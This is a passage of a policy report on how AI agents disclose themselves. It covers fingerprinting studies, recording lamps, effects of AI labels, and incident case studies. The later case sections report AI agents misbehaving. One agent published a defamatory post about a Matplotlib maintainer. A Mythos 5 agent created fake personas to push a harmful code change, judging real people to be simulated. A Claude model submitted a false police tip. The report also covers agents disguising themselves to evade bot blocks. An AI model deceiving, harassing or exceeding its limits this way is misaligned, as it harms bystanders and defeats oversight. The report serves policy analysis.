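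For commercial agents, disclosure on request has an advantage over most other signals because checking it requires no equipment. EU law already requires a truthful answer when someone asks whether they are dealing with an AI, and an authority, a journalist or a suspicious shopkeeper can check this with one question. A false answer would also be better evidence of a violation than a missing label, which a company can blame on an oversight.

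### Recognising agents that don't declare themselves

Websites can try to recognise AI agents without their cooperation by using a technique called fingerprinting. The website records many small characteristics of a visitor's software and of how the visitor uses the page, and a program trained on known examples estimates who or what is visiting. Older versions identify individual browsers and people, and two studies from 2026 apply the technique to AI agents.

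*FP-Agent* tested seven agents on a website built for the purpose. Each agent made 1,000 visits, booking a flight, shopping or taking part in a forum. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers and produced 546 usable sessions. A program was meant to classify each session as the work of a person or of a specific one of the seven agents.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested six agents, running each 30 times, along with 30 people and three conventional crawlers that read websites without an AI model. They also recorded how each visitor's software communicated with the server, which a website can observe before the visitor has done much on the page.

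Both studies report their results mainly as F1 scores. For each type of visitor, precision P is the share of sessions given that label that really belong to the type, and recall R is the share of that type's sessions that the program finds. The score combines them as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It reaches 1 only if the program makes no mistakes of either kind. The studies then average the score over all types of visitor.

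| Study | Information available to the program | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *FP-Agent* | Browser characteristics only | 0.82 |
| *FP-Agent* | Behaviour on the page, with or without browser characteristics | 1.00 (rounded) |
| *FP-Agent* | Behaviour only, on a task missing from the training data | 0.63–0.80 |
| *FP-Agent* | Both, on a task missing from the training data | 0.93–0.97 |
| Kang and colleagues | Everything from a complete visit | 1.00 |
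| Kang and colleagues | Everything from the first three requests | Just over 0.60 |

Websites can therefore still detect agents that don't identify themselves. In *FP-Agent*, the detection program came close to its best performance after only about a minute of activity. That is fast enough for a website to respond during a visit, for example by asking the visitor to identify itself before posting.

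The same study tested Cloudflare's free bot controls on the seven agents. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot, so they were probably responding to Manus's own declaration. The other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare's paid products may do better, but a volunteer's website is more likely to use the free controls.

### How far the laboratory results carry

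The perfect scores come from small groups of people, so the false-alarm rates remain quite uncertain. *FP-Agent* set aside a fifth of its sessions for testing, which would include about 109 of its 546 human sessions. If the program wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of all human visits, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.973 to the power of 109) of making no mistakes in 109 independent sessions. A perfect score therefore can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. On a website with a million human visits, that would mean up to 27,000 false alarms.

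The test by Kang and colleagues had only 30 people, so by the same calculation the rate could be as high as almost 10 per cent. The real rates may be far lower, but neither study is large enough to show it. The students' sessions also weren't independent, because each student contributed several.

The people were not very varied either, as undergraduates are mostly young and used to computers. Someone who has a tremor or uses assistive software may use a page in ways that resemble neither the students nor the agents, but the program would still have to put them in one of its categories.

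In the study by Kang and colleagues, participants used the researchers' laptop to keep their own network details out of the records, so the program could partly learn to recognise the laptop. The researchers checked for a related problem by removing characteristics that might reveal where a visit came from. The program still identified every agent and person correctly from complete visits, mostly by their behaviour on the page.

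*FP-Agent* can only identify agents it was trained on. It will label a new agent as a familiar one or as a person until someone retrains it with examples of that agent. Updates to existing agents could cause similar errors. Kang and colleagues didn't test their program on later versions, but they expect its performance to decline without regular retraining.

Neither study tested agents built to escape recognition. *FP-Agent* found no sign that the agents, as supplied, actively evaded detection, but predicts an arms race if websites begin to act on fingerprints. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person consistently in every respect would take a lot of resources, but they leave testing this to future work. They acknowledge that an agent that imitated a person perfectly would defeat their method.

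### Voluntary disclosure and outside detection compared

A voluntary signal carries information that an outside observer can't easily obtain. A signed request identifies a company, and an agent that introduces itself as the EU guidelines describe also names the party it acts for. A fingerprint identifies at most the product. If a volunteer maintainer's platform attributes a message to Browser Use, the maintainer still doesn't know which of its many users was responsible.

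Detection doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, and it can also make honesty more attractive. Undeclared agents send unsigned requests, but so do people. If websites could tell most of these agents from people, they could slow down only the agents, and operators would gain less by not declaring them. Detection doesn't have to be perfect for this, as long as it rarely mistakes people for agents.

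An agent that doesn't disclose itself misleads the people who deal with it, while a detector's false alarm harms someone who did nothing unusual. That person may lose access to a website or have a message marked as machine-written, and may have no practical way to prove the detector wrong. A signature can't cause this harm, because a person's browser doesn't produce one by accident.

### What fingerprinting costs human visitors

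A website has to examine every visitor to find the agents, and the information that distinguishes agents from people also tells people apart. In *FP-Agent*, the 56 students produced 57 distinct browser fingerprints, although the most common one accounted for an eighth of the sessions.

Browsing habits can also help identify people. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Crichton and colleagues that followed 150,000 users over two years and found their habits to be highly distinctive and slow to change. By that study's measure, a user lost 78 to 85 per cent of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new session. Combining habits with browser characteristics identified people among 100,000 users with an F1 score of 0.869. Changing these habits is harder than deleting cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser.

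Both teams treated their participants' data as sensitive. *FP-Agent* gave human participants a separate version of its website that scrambled their network addresses and switched off scripts that collect identifying details. It recorded who had earned course credit on a page without tracking. A commercial website has much less reason to be this careful, because it can use the same data for advertising and for spotting customers who open second accounts.

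Fingerprinting requires no action from visitors, who usually don't know it is happening. Using it to tell people about hidden AI systems would therefore mean secretly observing those same people. Requests signed by agents impose none of this on human visitors, and personhood credentials at least let people decide whether to enrol.

A website could reduce the intrusion by running the check only when an account posts or buys something, analyzing the data immediately and keeping only the result. That would often be enough for a maintainer, who needs to know whether an agent wrote a particular message but doesn't need to know who has been reading the page. Visitors would still have to trust the website to delete the data.

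## Experiments on whether people notice and understand the signals

A website's software can check every visitor for signs of an AI agent, but lamps, labels and spoken notices depend on people noticing and understanding them. People may be busy or looking elsewhere, or may mistake a light for something harmless.

### A webcam light in the laboratory

The most informative experiment on recording lights is in *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015), which measured how often people noticed the light beside a laptop's camera. The 98 participants believed the study was about how people do tasks on a computer. They spent ten to fifteen minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk. At a random moment, the webcam recorded them for ten seconds with its blue light on. This happened again later, while they filled in a printed test on the desk in front of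 the laptop.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything unexpected had happened. They then asked them to tick what had happened on a list of possible events, which included the light and the recording. A second experiment, with 81 new people, used only the talk and the printed test. For 44 of them, a large red camera symbol also blinked on the screen whenever the webcam was on.

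| Task and signal | Noticed, without a prompt | Noticed, with the list | Ticked that the webcam recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer task, light only (98 people) | 27.6% | 44.9% | 33.7% |
| Printed test, light only (98) | 0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Talk, light only (37) | 16.2% | 40.5% | 37.8% |
| Talk, light and red symbol (44) | 65.9% | 93.2% | 25.0% |
| Printed test, light only (37) | 2.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
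| Printed test, light and red symbol (44) | 40.9% | 59.1% | 18.2% |

The list probably reminded some people of a light they had seen and led others to guess, so the true rate for the first computer task may be between 28 and 45 per cent. The webcam recordings showed a similar share of participants, 49 per cent, looking at the camera. However, there were no recordings with the light off to show how often people glance at the camera anyway.

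The printed test is closer to a bystander's situation because the person is focused on something other than the device. Hardly anyone in that test noticed the light, although it was right in front of them.

Noticing the light also didn't guarantee understanding it. In the first experiment, 20 of the 44 people who ticked the light did not tick the recording. Some may have overlooked that they could tick several answers, so Portnoff and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit on misunderstanding. The red symbol provides clearer evidence. It more than doubled the share of people who noticed something during the talk, but no more of them realised that the webcam was recording. The apparent drop from 38 to 25 per cent could be chance. Several described red arrows or shapes. More people could likewise notice a larger lamp on a pair of glasses without realising that the camera is recording.

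Even people who see the light and know what it is for may not draw the right conclusion. In a separate online survey of 492 people, 19 remembered their webcam light coming on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen attributed it to normal behaviour or human error, and the other had a computer infected with ransomware.

### What is known about smart glasses

*Beyond LED status lights* (Koelle, Wolf and Boll, 2018) examines privacy notices for body-worn cameras. According to *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025), research by Koelle and others found that status lights were often too subtle and that participants strongly preferred a physical shutter. This preference makes sense, since a status light may be dark only because it has failed.

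Most newer studies of glasses survey people's opinions and don't measure what they notice. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 293 people in China as potential bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. Only 41.3 per cent of the bystanders and 35.3 per cent of the wearers considered the glasses' lights sufficient. Among the bystanders, 41.6 per cent said the lights were too small and easy to overlook, 38.6 per cent said they disappeared in bright surroundings, and 37.5 per cent said they meant nothing to people who didn't know the product. Sound was the most popular addition, chosen by 71.7 per cent of bystanders.

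These answers came from people who had just seen labelled photographs of the lights and read an explanation of them. Over 80 per cent had a university degree. The survey therefore shows that informed people distrust the lights, but it can't show how many people who hadn't been told about the lights would notice one in a street.

The light's colour may add to the confusion. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) analysed YouTube videos about wearable devices and found users of Meta's glasses complaining that the white light was too subtle in daylight and that people expect a recording light to be red.

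An anecdote provides weak evidence that bystanders don't notice the light on camera glasses. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* quotes a New York Times reporter who took 200 photos and videos on trains, on hiking trails and in parks without anyone looking at the light. The blogger replies that he has taken thousands of pictures in public with a conspicuous camera and people didn't notice that either. If so, a better light would solve only part of the problem, because people in public places aren't watching for cameras.

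A bystander who misses the light might still recognise the glasses. In July 2026 the review site Security.org surveyed 1,096 US adults for its *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026). Although 71 per cent were at least somewhat familiar with camera glasses, only 20 per cent felt very confident that they could recognise a pair in public, and 22 per cent had no confidence at all. The survey did not test whether the confident respondents were right.

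Wearers seldom make up for this by telling people they are recording. Of 103 owners in the same survey, 4 per cent said they always tell people nearby when they record in public, 7 per cent said often, and 23 per cent said never. The sample is small and doesn't represent all owners. The real rate of disclosure may be even lower than reported, because people tend to describe themselves favourably.

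### Turquoise lamps and signs on self-driving cars

Mercedes-Benz has tested turquoise lamps, meant to be lit while a car drives itself, on public roads in California and Germany. In California, its test cars drove themselves for 181 hours with the lamps on and 141 hours with them off, at up to 40 miles per hour. Cars behind them stayed an average of 49.5 feet back with the lamps on and 48.4 feet back with them off. Mercedes-Benz interprets the difference as a positive response from other drivers.

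But the average time gap was slightly shorter with the lamps on, at 1.65 seconds instead of 1.69. The time gap matters more for safety, because it determines how long the driver behind has to react. Slightly faster traffic during the runs with lamps on would explain both results, in which case the lamps may have changed nothing.

The company also counted aggressive events, such as another car cutting in. There were 52 with the lamps on and 36 with them off, or 0.29 and 0.26 per hour, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few events, by a simple estimate, the true rate with the lamps on could be anywhere from about a quarter lower to about 70 per cent higher than with them off. In Germany, following distances just after the system took over didn't differ measurably between cars with and without lit lamps. Test drivers noted five occasions when overtaking drivers seemed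 to slow down to look.

Other drivers in the two road tests were not asked whether they had seen the lamps or knew what turquoise meant. Their driving may have stayed the same because they did not notice the lamps, did not understand them, or understood them and saw no reason to react. Unchanged driving would even be a good result if the lamps are mainly for police officers and pedestrians.

Surveys have measured approval instead. Mercedes-Benz questioned about 1,770 US road users, and 63 per cent liked the idea of making automated driving recognisable. Support was higher at the end of the questionnaire than at the start, and the company attributes the early doubts to confusion about what the lamps were for. That suggests people need to be told what the colour means. The meaning may also become harder to learn, because Japanese rules allow blue-green lamps on ordinary cars. Abe, Kato and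 colleagues, who point this out, are studying whether a changing brightness could distinguish the genuine lamps.

There is better evidence on written signs. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 study for the US road safety agency, in which researchers drove a Cadillac on motorways in Maryland. The car looked ordinary on some trips, while on others it had "self-driving" written on its sides and rear and an illuminated sign that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". A person was in charge throughout, sometimes helped by a driver-assistance system.

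An observer in the back seat watched 3,758 drivers pass. About 3 per cent looked at the ordinary-looking car for more than two seconds, compared with 30 per cent when it carried the signs. Average passing times rose from about 4.5 seconds to between 5.5 and 6 seconds, and drivers were more likely to move a lane further away. Jenness and colleagues found no significant difference in tailgating or cutting in when the car carried the signs.

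Most of this could be a reaction to an odd-looking car. But drivers looked surprised more often and tailgated less when the sign read ON than when it read OFF. The car looked almost identical in both cases, so at least some drivers must have read the words and responded to their meaning. The observer presumably knew what the sign read, which could have influenced the judgements about surprise but not the tailgating figures, which came from radar.

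The long looks that a noticeable signal draws can also be dangerous in traffic, because earlier research links glances of more than two seconds away from the road to a higher crash risk. Car industry representatives object more broadly in UNECE's *Position paper on ADS marker lamps*, submitted to the UN body that writes vehicle regulations. They argue that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit from the lamps in real traffic, and they worry that people might target marked cars or fake the signal.

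### What happens when people learn they are talking to an AI

People notice signals more easily in conversation, because a spoken sentence is hard to miss. The experiments on conversation mostly test what people do once they know an AI is active.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known result. A financial services company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, randomly assigned to human staff or an AI voice. Without disclosure, the AI sold as much as proficient employees and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself as an AI before the conversation started, the purchase rate fell by 79.7 per cent.

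Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Both groups talked to the same AI, so the difference came from what customers believed about it. The effect was smaller when customers were told later in the call or had previous experience with AI.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found a similar penalty in an experiment without a sales pitch. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, people repeatedly played a game in which both sides gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, as long as the people thought they were playing with a human. Telling people they were playing with a bot removed this advantage, and they didn't overcome their prejudice even after many rounds with a cooperative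 bot.

More recent experiments on political persuasion contradict this. The AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study made no practical difference, though participants already knew most of the information in it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies and attributed them to an AI, to a human expert or to nobody. Nearly everyone believed the attribution, yet all three groups changed their minds by about the same amount.

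The kind of decision people face probably explains much of the difference. A reader can judge a policy argument on its content, whoever wrote it. Someone taking out a loan over the phone relies on the caller to understand their situation and deal fairly with them, and may feel more politeness towards a person than towards a machine. Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2022) found a similar pattern in *Trust me, I'm a bot*. When the service mattered a great deal to customers, disclosure reduced their trust, and with it their loyalty. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure helped, apparently because customers expected less of a machine.

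Results may also depend on when a study was run. Luo and colleagues ran their experiment before most people had used a capable chatbot, and their finding about experienced customers suggests that the penalty should shrink as more people gain experience. But the newer results come mainly from text and from participants who agreed to take part in a study, so they are a poor guide to how people react to an unexpected phone call at a shop.

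### Why a penalty leads operators to hide or blur the signal

If disclosure cuts sales by 79.7 per cent, an operator that discloses needs almost five times as many calls to sell the same amount (1 / 0.203 ≈ 4.9). AI calls are cheap, but the supply of potential customers is limited, and the operator also competes with firms that don't disclose. Suppose two firms each call 10,000 people, and the firm that doesn't disclose sells to 500 of them. The firm that does can expect about 100 sales. A fine makes disclosure more profitable only if it is large and likely enough to outweigh the profit on the other 400 sales.

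The operator can make a disclosure less effective without lying outright. Luo and colleagues' finding about timing gives it a reason to disclose late, when the customer has almost decided. It can also use a human first name or a vague word such as "assistant", or speak the notice quickly along with the company's name and opening hours. The EU guidelines rule out the vague word and the late notice, but a rule that only requires disclosure at some point allows all these tactics.

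Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found across 13 experiments that people who admitted using AI in their work were trusted less than those who kept quiet, but people exposed by someone else were trusted least. If this also holds for companies that use AI callers, they benefit from staying silent only while customers are unlikely to find out.

*In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024), a 14-day diary study of 15 people wearing camera glasses, found that wearers wanted conspicuous indicators so that others would know about a recording, but also less noticeable ones to avoid attracting attention. A manufacturer that listens only to its customers will hear both requests, but not the views of the people being filmed.

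### Repeated notices

People respond less to a signal the more often they see it without consequences, an effect called habituation. Most of the evidence comes from computer security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over several days. Attention fell with each repetition and recovered partly overnight, but still declined over the week. In a three-week field experiment with phone apps, people also heeded warnings less over time. Warnings that changed their appearance lost less of their effect.

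The textbook advice is to make security features the same everywhere. This helps people learn what a signal means, but a signal that always looks the same is also the easiest to stop noticing.

Habituation isn't inevitable, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked past 70 per cent of warnings about a website's encryption, but Chrome and Firefox users clicked past fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and phishing. Encryption warnings often appeared on harmless sites, so people had learned that ignoring them was safe. The warnings' design mattered too, since Firefox users clicked past encryption warnings only about half as often as Chrome users.

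An announcement that a caller is an AI is likely to resemble the encryption warning, because most such calls will be harmless. After the fiftieth, a shopkeeper may no longer notice the opening sentence. That would do little harm if the shopkeeper already assumes that callers are machines. Failing to notice a light on glasses is worse, because the light is meant to prompt a decision about a particular moment. The worry about "LED fatigue" at Meta is therefore reasonable up to a point.

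### Should AI voices sound robotic?

*AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, proposes passing AI voices through a ring modulator so that every word is recognizable as AI speech. Film and television have long used this audio effect for robots. It multiplies the voice by a steady low tone, which splits each frequency in the voice into two. With a 30-hertz tone, for example, a component at 200 hertz becomes one at 170 and one at 230. The frequencies lose the regular spacing of a natural voice, which makes the voice sound metallic, but it remains easy to understand. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard tone between 30 and 80 hertz and a minimum strength for the effect.

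The proposal avoids several weaknesses of a spoken notice. Someone who joins the call halfway through still hears the signal, and the operator can't rush it or save it for the end. It doesn't depend on language, and it would also reach people who never think to ask.

Criminals, the callers people most need to recognise, will leave out the metallic effect. If honest AI voices all sound metallic, people may trust a natural-sounding voice more, so a cloned voice could become more convincing than it is now. Supporters can reply that companies selling voice software could build the effect in. This would stop careless and mildly dishonest operators from omitting it, but not those who run open models themselves.

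A strict rule would also harm people who have lost their own voice and speak through synthetic ones, because it would make them sound like machines in every conversation. Exempting them would give others a loophole. Commercial operators would presumably object that a robotic sound keeps reminding customers that they are talking to a machine, knowledge that reduced sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment. For customers, that reminder is a reason to support the proposal.

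The proposal is an essay, not an experiment. Most adults who grew up with film robots would probably understand the meaning at once, but this should be tested before any law is made. A listening test over ordinary phone lines, with older people and listeners from different countries, would be cheap. Under the EU guidelines a tone alone is not enough disclosure, so providers there might need the spoken sentence as well.

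### From signal to informed bystander

The share of bystanders whom a signal informs, *I*, is a product of three shares:

I = e × n × u

Here *e* is the share of devices that emit the signal, *n* is the share of people who notice it, and *u* is the share of those people who understand it. Meta's estimate that people have tampered with less than 0.1 per cent of its glasses gives an *e* of about 0.999. The first webcam experiment supplies the other two:

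| Situation | e | n | u | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the device | 0.999 | 0.449 | 0.545 | 24% |
| Attention on something nearby | 0.999 | 0.051 | 0.60 | 3% |

The last two factors can be multiplied because they come from the same people and *u* counts only those who noticed the light. The product is slightly low because it leaves out nine people in the computer task who ticked the recording but not the light. Including them, 33.7 per cent appeared to know about the recording. The 0.60 in the second row is based on only five people.

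The table is an illustration, not an estimate for smart glasses, because Meta's figure can't strictly be multiplied with the others. Meta's figure counts devices, not recordings, and concerns glasses in 2026, whereas the webcam results concern laptops in a laboratory in 2014. A white light blinking on a face at eye level may be easier to notice than a steady blue one above a screen, or harder to notice in sunlight from across a street.

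On a phone call, the bystander often gets no signal without asking. In *RealityTest*, 31 per cent of participants asked directly, and models contacting strangers for a business disclosed that they were AI in 22 to 29 per cent of cases. Combining these rates suggests that 7 to 9 per cent of people would learn they were talking to an AI. However, the rates come from different parts of the study, and participants had been told to find out whether the other side was human, so a busy shopkeeper would probably ask less often.

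The weakest factor differs between calls and the recording light. Calls would improve most if the AI disclosed without being asked. For the light, doubling *n* would double the result, while raising *e* from 0.999 to 1 would add almost nothing to the average. However, the average is misleading for people filmed with deliberately modified glasses. Their *e* is zero, so making the light brighter or more familiar would not help them.

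## Cases in which affected people were not told

In some well-documented cases, people chose to hide an AI system or their own role in running it. In others, an agent misled strangers without being asked to, and its operator found out only afterwards.

### The Zurich accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where about 3.8 million members invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Several accounts claimed experiences that a model cannot have, such as being a rape victim or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, location and politics from their earlier posts.

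Members got no signal that an AI was active, and the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments gave them reason to assume they were arguing with people. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments. Reddit later said its systems had detected many of the accounts, but this didn't alert members that they had been talking to an AI. The researchers informed the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told members on 26 April, about five months after the first comments.

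The researchers argued that disclosure would have ruined the experiment, that malicious groups could already secretly do the same, and that a team member had read every comment before it was posted. The moderators answered that nobody had consented and that other researchers had studied AI persuasion without experimenting on people who didn't know about it. Reddit's chief lawyer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

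The moderators have the better argument. The researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed that some replies would come from an AI, without telling them which ones. The participants would have been more suspicious and the results a little less realistic, but nobody would have shared memories of abuse with an invented victim without knowing that it might be an AI.

Watermarks might have helped the moderators if the companies behind the models had added them to the text. One comment is often too short for a reliable test, but a moderator could have pooled everything a suspicious account had posted. A legal duty might have been of limited help, because the EU's guidelines exempt AI-written messages that a person properly reviews and sends as their own, and the Zurich team did review each comment. But it is doubtful that someone who posts under an invented identity is sending a message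 "as their own".

### Perplexity's crawler and shopping agent

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of reading websites whose owners had barred its crawler. The owners could recognize Perplexity's declared crawler by its name, but according to Cloudflare, other visits made for Perplexity looked like those of an ordinary browser.

Cloudflare investigated after customers complained that Perplexity's answers still included content from pages they had blocked. It created new websites that no search engine listed, closed them to all automated visitors, then asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity made three to six million undeclared requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million declared ones, and removed the company from its list of verified bots.

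Perplexity replied that it used Browserbase's browsers for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, and that most of the undeclared traffic came from Browserbase's other customers. It also argued that Cloudflare had mistaken its assistant, which fetches pages only when a user asks, for a crawler.

The first reply may explain the totals, but not how the contents of the test websites appeared in Perplexity's own answers. The second reply is stronger, because Cloudflare's staff were in effect users asking about particular pages. Signed requests could have resolved much of the disagreement over numbers, since Cloudflare could have attributed every request signed with Perplexity's key, but not the question of whether an assistant has to obey a rule written for crawlers. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells tools for controlling automated visits.

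Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Amazon alleges in its complaint that the agent presented itself as Google's Chrome and that Perplexity ignored repeated requests to stop. Amazon says it noticed in August, the month after Comet's launch. A small shop with no security team would probably not have noticed so soon.

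Amazon argues that a company that shops in someone else's store should do so openly and respect the store's decision on whether to take part, as delivery services do with restaurants. It also says that unidentified agents put customers' accounts at risk. Perplexity answers that its agent acts only on the customer's instructions and with the customer's login, so it should have the same permissions as the customer, and that Amazon shouldn't get to choose which assistant people use. Perplexity also suspects that Amazon mainly wants to protect its advertising, which an agent ignores.

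In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's Comet agent from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that the agent entered those accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Later that month the Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal. Both rulings concern permission to enter a computer system, and neither created a general duty for AI agents to identify themselves.

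Perplexity's argument about standing would still hold if the agent identified itself, since Comet could label its requests as its own, made on behalf of a logged-in customer. But a shop that can recognise the agent can also block it. It would be much easier to demand identification if shops had to accept agents that act for a genuine customer, but that would take away the choice to refuse them, which Amazon is fighting for.

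### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library Matplotlib, was in almost exactly the position of the maintainer described at the start. An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The AI agent behind the account then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), the agent wrote that his decision was about "ego and insecurity, not project protection" and apologised the next day.

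In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had kept the task for newcomers so that they could learn from a small job with a real effect. Writing it up took him longer than making the change would have, and that effort is wasted when an agent completes the task.

Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI. Willison (2026) noted that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that the account's profile carried a string of crustacean emoji, a hint of OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agent. But Shambaugh had no way to find the operator. When he wrote his second post about it, the agent was still active and nobody had claimed it.

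The attack also reached people who had never dealt with the agent. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up. It later withdrew the article.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later post on Longterm Wiki, the operator called the agent a social experiment and had left it running for six days after the attack, without explaining why. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. An identifier issued by one model company would therefore have led to only part of the record.

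An identifier tied to the GitHub account would have been more useful. GitHub's terms already make a human responsible for every automated account, but other users can't see who that is. If the identifier had worked like a licence plate, GitHub could have contacted the operator within hours of a complaint. This would have required GitHub to verify the operator's identity, because a throwaway email address doesn't show who someone is.

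It is unclear whether the operator wanted the attack. Shambaugh thinks a human may have ordered it, or it may have grown out of the "soul" document, which defines an OpenClaw agent's personality and which the agent can rewrite. He thinks the difference matters little, because either way someone can now harass many people without being traceable. Nobody can verify the operator's own account, because the operator is anonymous. In either case, the operator chose to stay hidden.

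### Fake accounts that nobody ordered

In July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted a harmful code change to a real open-source project during a security test by the UK's AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to accept it. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had given it a difficult puzzle on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against misuse.

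The people on the other end saw only ordinary-looking accounts. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the change and posted a warning. OODA Loop's *How a Texas student blew the whistle on a rogue AI* recounts that two other users then argued in detail that he was wrong. Demir held firm, but he thought he had caught a human hacker. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the project's maintainer, not Demir, refused the change. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake personas, according to Carrier Management (2026).

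The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI and GitHub notified the users involved before AISI published its report on 4 August, so those users learned of the AI's role within about ten days. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) confirmed that the attempt had caused no real-world harm.

Evidence that the accounts were linked would have helped Demir more than a label reading "AI". He judged the code correctly without knowing who had written it. The fake supporters were dangerous because they seemed independent of one another, and a less confident person might have given in to them. If all the accounts had signed their requests with the same key, GitHub could have seen that they were connected. Personhood credentials would also have made the extra personas hard to create.

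Letting the model decide when to send such a signal would be unwise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

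A model that classes a person as part of a simulation may not apply an instruction to identify itself to people. This is a problem for the EU's advice that providers give agents such an instruction wherever they are likely to meet a person. Software outside the agent could instead sign everything that leaves the test network and block whatever it can't sign. GitHub would then have known from the first request which institution to call.

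### The false murder tip

The Philadelphia police run a website where people can send tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, filled in the site's tip form during an automated test in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The tip claimed that its author recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

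The police had no sign that the tip came from an AI. At about 30 words, it was well below the roughly 150 words at which the EU's code of practice starts to require a watermark. The tip could also have harmed people who would never see it, such as the victim's family, or a local resident if detectives had followed it up. The police found it in their records marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

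According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it. The police learned of it nine days later, on 7 October, and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists the tip among several kinds of unintended action on real websites and describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

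Signed requests would have suited this case well because Anthropic had no reason to hide and controlled the software that ran the test. If Anthropic had signed the test's requests, the police website could have refused the form automatically or recorded which company had sent it. The signature would have been useless if the website didn't check it, and a city police department may not have bought the service that checks signatures.

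### What a duty on operators can reach

The Zurich researchers and the person behind MJ Rathbun decided what to reveal. Perplexity also decided how its agent would appear to Amazon, although it disputes that this was concealment. A legal duty to disclose, with credible penalties, can change such decisions. Software that discloses by default achieves little in such cases, because an operator who wants to hide can turn the disclosure off.

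AISI and Anthropic made no comparable decision about the fake accounts or the tip. Fines for deliberate deception can't deter something nobody intends, and a law such as California's SB 1001, which requires an intent to mislead, wouldn't apply. A default signal is much more promising, since these operators had no motive to remove it. For the same reason, rules for agents that act without being told to should cover how the operator builds and monitors the system, regardless of what anyone meant it to do.

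The EU's duty to design AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI comes close to this. However, the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a test that was supposed to stay in a simulation but reached real people. The operators and known victims in Philadelphia and in AISI's test were outside EU jurisdiction anyway.

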